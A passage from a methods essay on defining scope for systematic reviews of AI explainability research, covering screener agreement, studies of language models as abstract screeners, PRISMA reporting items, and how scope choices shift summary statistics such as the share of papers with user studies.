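The disagreements can also show what is wrong with the rule. If 15 of the 20 concern steering, the rule probably doesn't specify whether controlling a model counts, and the reviewers should settle this in writing before they continue. If they only discussed each paper individually, the next team would have the same problem.

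Even trained screeners can have low agreement on which records to include. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared ways of screening 1,131 records for a review of what people's gaze means in social situations. The lead reviewer and a team of four assistants agreed on 72.8% of the records, with a kappa of 0.447, although they had practised on 28 records and discussed the results. Their task resembled screening for explainability research, because many studies track eye movements without examining what a gaze means to others, just as many papers use SHAP without trying to understand a model.

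Figalová and colleagues point out that in such subjects, different phenomena may share a label and closely related ones may have different labels. Explainability research has both problems, for example in how it uses "counterfactual" and "recourse".

### Screening with language models

Screening takes so long that reviewers increasingly give titles and abstracts to a language model. Huotala and colleagues tested this against the original reviewers' decisions in 24 published software engineering reviews. On a sample of the papers, eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, wrongly excluded 59% of the relevant papers on average, compared with 49% for seven older models. The newer models were more selective, so a larger share of the papers they included were relevant.

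On a measure that counts both kinds of error, the newer models did slightly better when each review had equal weight and slightly worse when all papers were pooled. Results varied much more between reviews than between models. On the full set of papers, models missed between 18% and 85% of the relevant papers, depending on the review. A good result on another topic is therefore weak evidence that a model can screen explainability papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but these results give little reason to assume that a newer model screens better.

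Huotala and colleagues also rewrote the inclusion criteria of seven reviews. They spelled out abbreviations, split compound criteria, turned negative criteria into positive ones, defined vague terms, and dropped criteria that nobody could check from an abstract. This improved recall only slightly. Most of these changes would help human readers too, and the last one matters for the evidence rule. If it is unclear from an abstract whether researchers intervened on a model, neither a person nor a language model should exclude the paper at that stage.

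Models have also missed relevant papers in medicine. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.79 for screening titles and abstracts about seven pathogens. Training a model for a specific review may help. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model for a review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. Its score on a combined measure of precision and recall was 81% higher than before fine-tuning. Few reviewers have that many ratings before they start, so this approach seems most useful for updating a large existing review.

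Language models compared better with people in Figalová and colleagues' study. The table shows how many of the 316 eligible records each method found, and how many of the 1,131 records it left for someone to read in full. When two screeners worked together, a record went on to full-text reading if either kept it.

| Screening method | Eligible records found | Share of records left to read in full |
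|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 262 (83%) | 42% |
| One GPT-5.4 run | 261 (83%) | 44% |
| Two GPT-5.4 runs | 276 (87%) | 48% |
| Lead reviewer and one GPT-5.4 run | 307 (97%) | 57% |
| Lead reviewer and the assistants | 310 (98%) | 57% |

Running the model twice helped much less than combining it with a person, because the two runs missed many of the same records. The runs used the same instructions and files but still disagreed about 94 records, 29 of them eligible. Batch size also seemed to matter. GPT-5.4 found only 67% of the eligible records when it received all 1,131 at once instead of in files of about 100.

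These percentages are probably too high. Figalová and colleagues checked eligibility only for records that at least one of four screening methods had kept, so they could not count eligible records that all four had missed. The lead reviewer also made the final eligibility decisions, which may have favoured her own earlier choices. Even so, the results support using a language model as a second reader, not as the only one.

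Four organisations that publish systematic reviews, including Cochrane, take a similar position in Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. They allow AI tools if review authors can show that the tools do not compromise the review's rigour, and they require human oversight. They note that a person screening abstracts alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and suggest that using an AI tool as a second reviewer could reduce that risk.

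Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their language model only what authors claimed, because they doubt that a model can judge whether a method really explains anything. This approach suits the label rule. A reviewer who uses the purpose rule asks the model for a harder judgement, so checking 25 answers, as Moshkovitz and colleagues did, would not be enough.

### What to report

PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a reporting standard for systematic reviews. *PRISMA-S* (2021) extends it with a 16-item checklist for literature searches, and gives as one reason that reviewers often report their searches poorly. Reviewers must, for example, name every database and the platform they used to search it, and include each search string exactly as they ran it.

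These standards cover what reviewers should disclose but not where they should set the boundary. Reviewers could follow all 16 items and still leave out probing without comment, as long as they reported a search string that didn't include it. Reviewers of explainability research therefore also need to list the neighbouring topics they left out and explain why. Sarpong and Commey do this well. They report their search strings and dates, list the kinds of work they include and exclude, and explain how they distinguish attribution from explanation and interpretability.

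A scope statement for a broad review might read: "We included papers that aim to help a specified audience understand how a trained model works or why it produced an output. We excluded papers that use attribution only to choose inputs or to study the data, and papers that steer a model without testing a claim about its internals." A reader could use this statement to reach the same decisions as the reviewers about the six invented papers, except perhaps on recourse, which the statement should address in a separate sentence.

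If a language model helped with screening, Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to report:

- the tool's name and version, and the dates of use
- what the authors used it for
- why it was suitable and how they validated it
- any interests they have in the tool, and who funded it
- its limitations, including possible biases

They also recommend publishing the prompts and outputs where possible. The results of Figalová and colleagues are a reason to report the number of records per prompt too, and whether a second run gave the same decisions.

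PRISMA-trAIce, a separate checklist for reporting the use of AI in reviews, appeared in December 2025, but it is not an official PRISMA extension. Moher and four other members of the PRISMA Executive wrote in *PRISMA-trAIce* (2026) that the checklist's developers had not followed the required process. The Executive agrees that PRISMA needs guidance on AI tools and is preparing its own.

### One heading or several

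A single heading is appropriate when a question means the same thing for every paper in the review. For example, a reviewer can check whether each explainability paper defines its objective or publishes its code. A review that maps all the ways people try to understand models should also cover probing, steering experiments and decision trees together, because its purpose is to show the whole range.

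Separate headings are better when the same result would mean different things for different kinds of paper. A missing user study is a serious gap in a paper that offers explanations to loan applicants, but not in one that probes for syntax, which has no such audience. Different kinds of evidence also need separate headings. If a review reports that 20 studies show language models "using" syntax, but 15 of them only trained probes, at most five support the claim.

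Suppose a reviewer finds 1,000 papers on attribution, counterfactuals and models that are interpretable by design, and 110 of them (11%) include a user study. The reviewer then adds 400 papers on probing and steering, of which 4 include a user study, and the share falls to about 8%.

| Scope | Papers | With a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scope | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |
| Probing and steering only | 400 | 4 | 1% |
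| Both together | 1,400 | 114 | 8.1% |

The share falls from 11% to 8.1%, although researchers are no less likely to test explanations on people. Publishing all three rows lets readers use the scope they prefer. The reviewer should choose the main scope and the alternative before seeing the results, to avoid being tempted to lead with the more striking number.

Trends also need separate figures for each group of papers. Suppose 500 papers in the original scope appear every year, while the number on probing and steering grows from 100 to 500 a year over a few years. If the share with a user study stays at 11% in the first group and 1% in the second, the combined share still falls from 9.3% to 6%. A reviewer who published only the combined figures might conclude that researchers were losing interest in users.

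Widening the scope can also make it less clear what counts as a user study. *From Attribution to Action* describes an experiment in which 190 people rated the emotion in text from a steered language model. They were judging the model's writing, not an explanation of how it worked, so the experiment qualifies only if "user study" means any experiment with human participants rather than just tests of explanations. The review should therefore define "user study" as carefully as it defines explainability.
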